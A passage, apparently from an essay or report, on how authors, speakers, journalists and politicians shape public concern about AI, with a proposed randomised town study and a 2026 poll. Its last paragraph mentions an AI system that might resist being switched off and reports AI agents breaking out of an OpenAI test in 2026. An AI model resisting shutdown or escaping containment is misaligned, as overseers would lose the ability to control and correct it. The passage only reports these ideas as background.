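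In the most convincing design, an author on a publicity tour would let a researcher choose at random which twenty of forty similar towns to visit, and would give interviews to the local newspaper and on local radio in those twenty. The researcher would then survey ordinary residents of all forty towns, most of whom would not have attended an event. Any difference in concern between the visited and unvisited towns would include the effect of what people picked up from the newspaper or their neighbours, which a study of the audience alone would miss.

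### Influence through journalists and politicians

Speakers and authors may influence the public mostly second-hand. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that voters took their opinions largely from trusted people in their communities, more than directly from the mass media. A talk to 200 people could therefore influence many others if a few of the listeners are editors, teachers or legislators. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen saying that the country needs to "pump the brakes" until it has rules for AI. His constituents may adopt that view without learning who first put it to politicians. No poll can trace the view to its source, and Van Hollen may have been responding to AI incidents or to voters rather than to speakers or authors.

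Speakers and authors may also have affected how people understood the news. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, can picture self-driving lorries running day and night down his local motorway, and he can see what that would do to his job without reading a book about it. Few people who use a chatbot would work out on their own that a later system might resist being switched off. Most people who have that idea got it from somebody else, though for many the source was probably *Terminator*. When AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test in the summer of 2026, reporters and readers already had an explanation that writers such as Bostrom had spent years making respectable.
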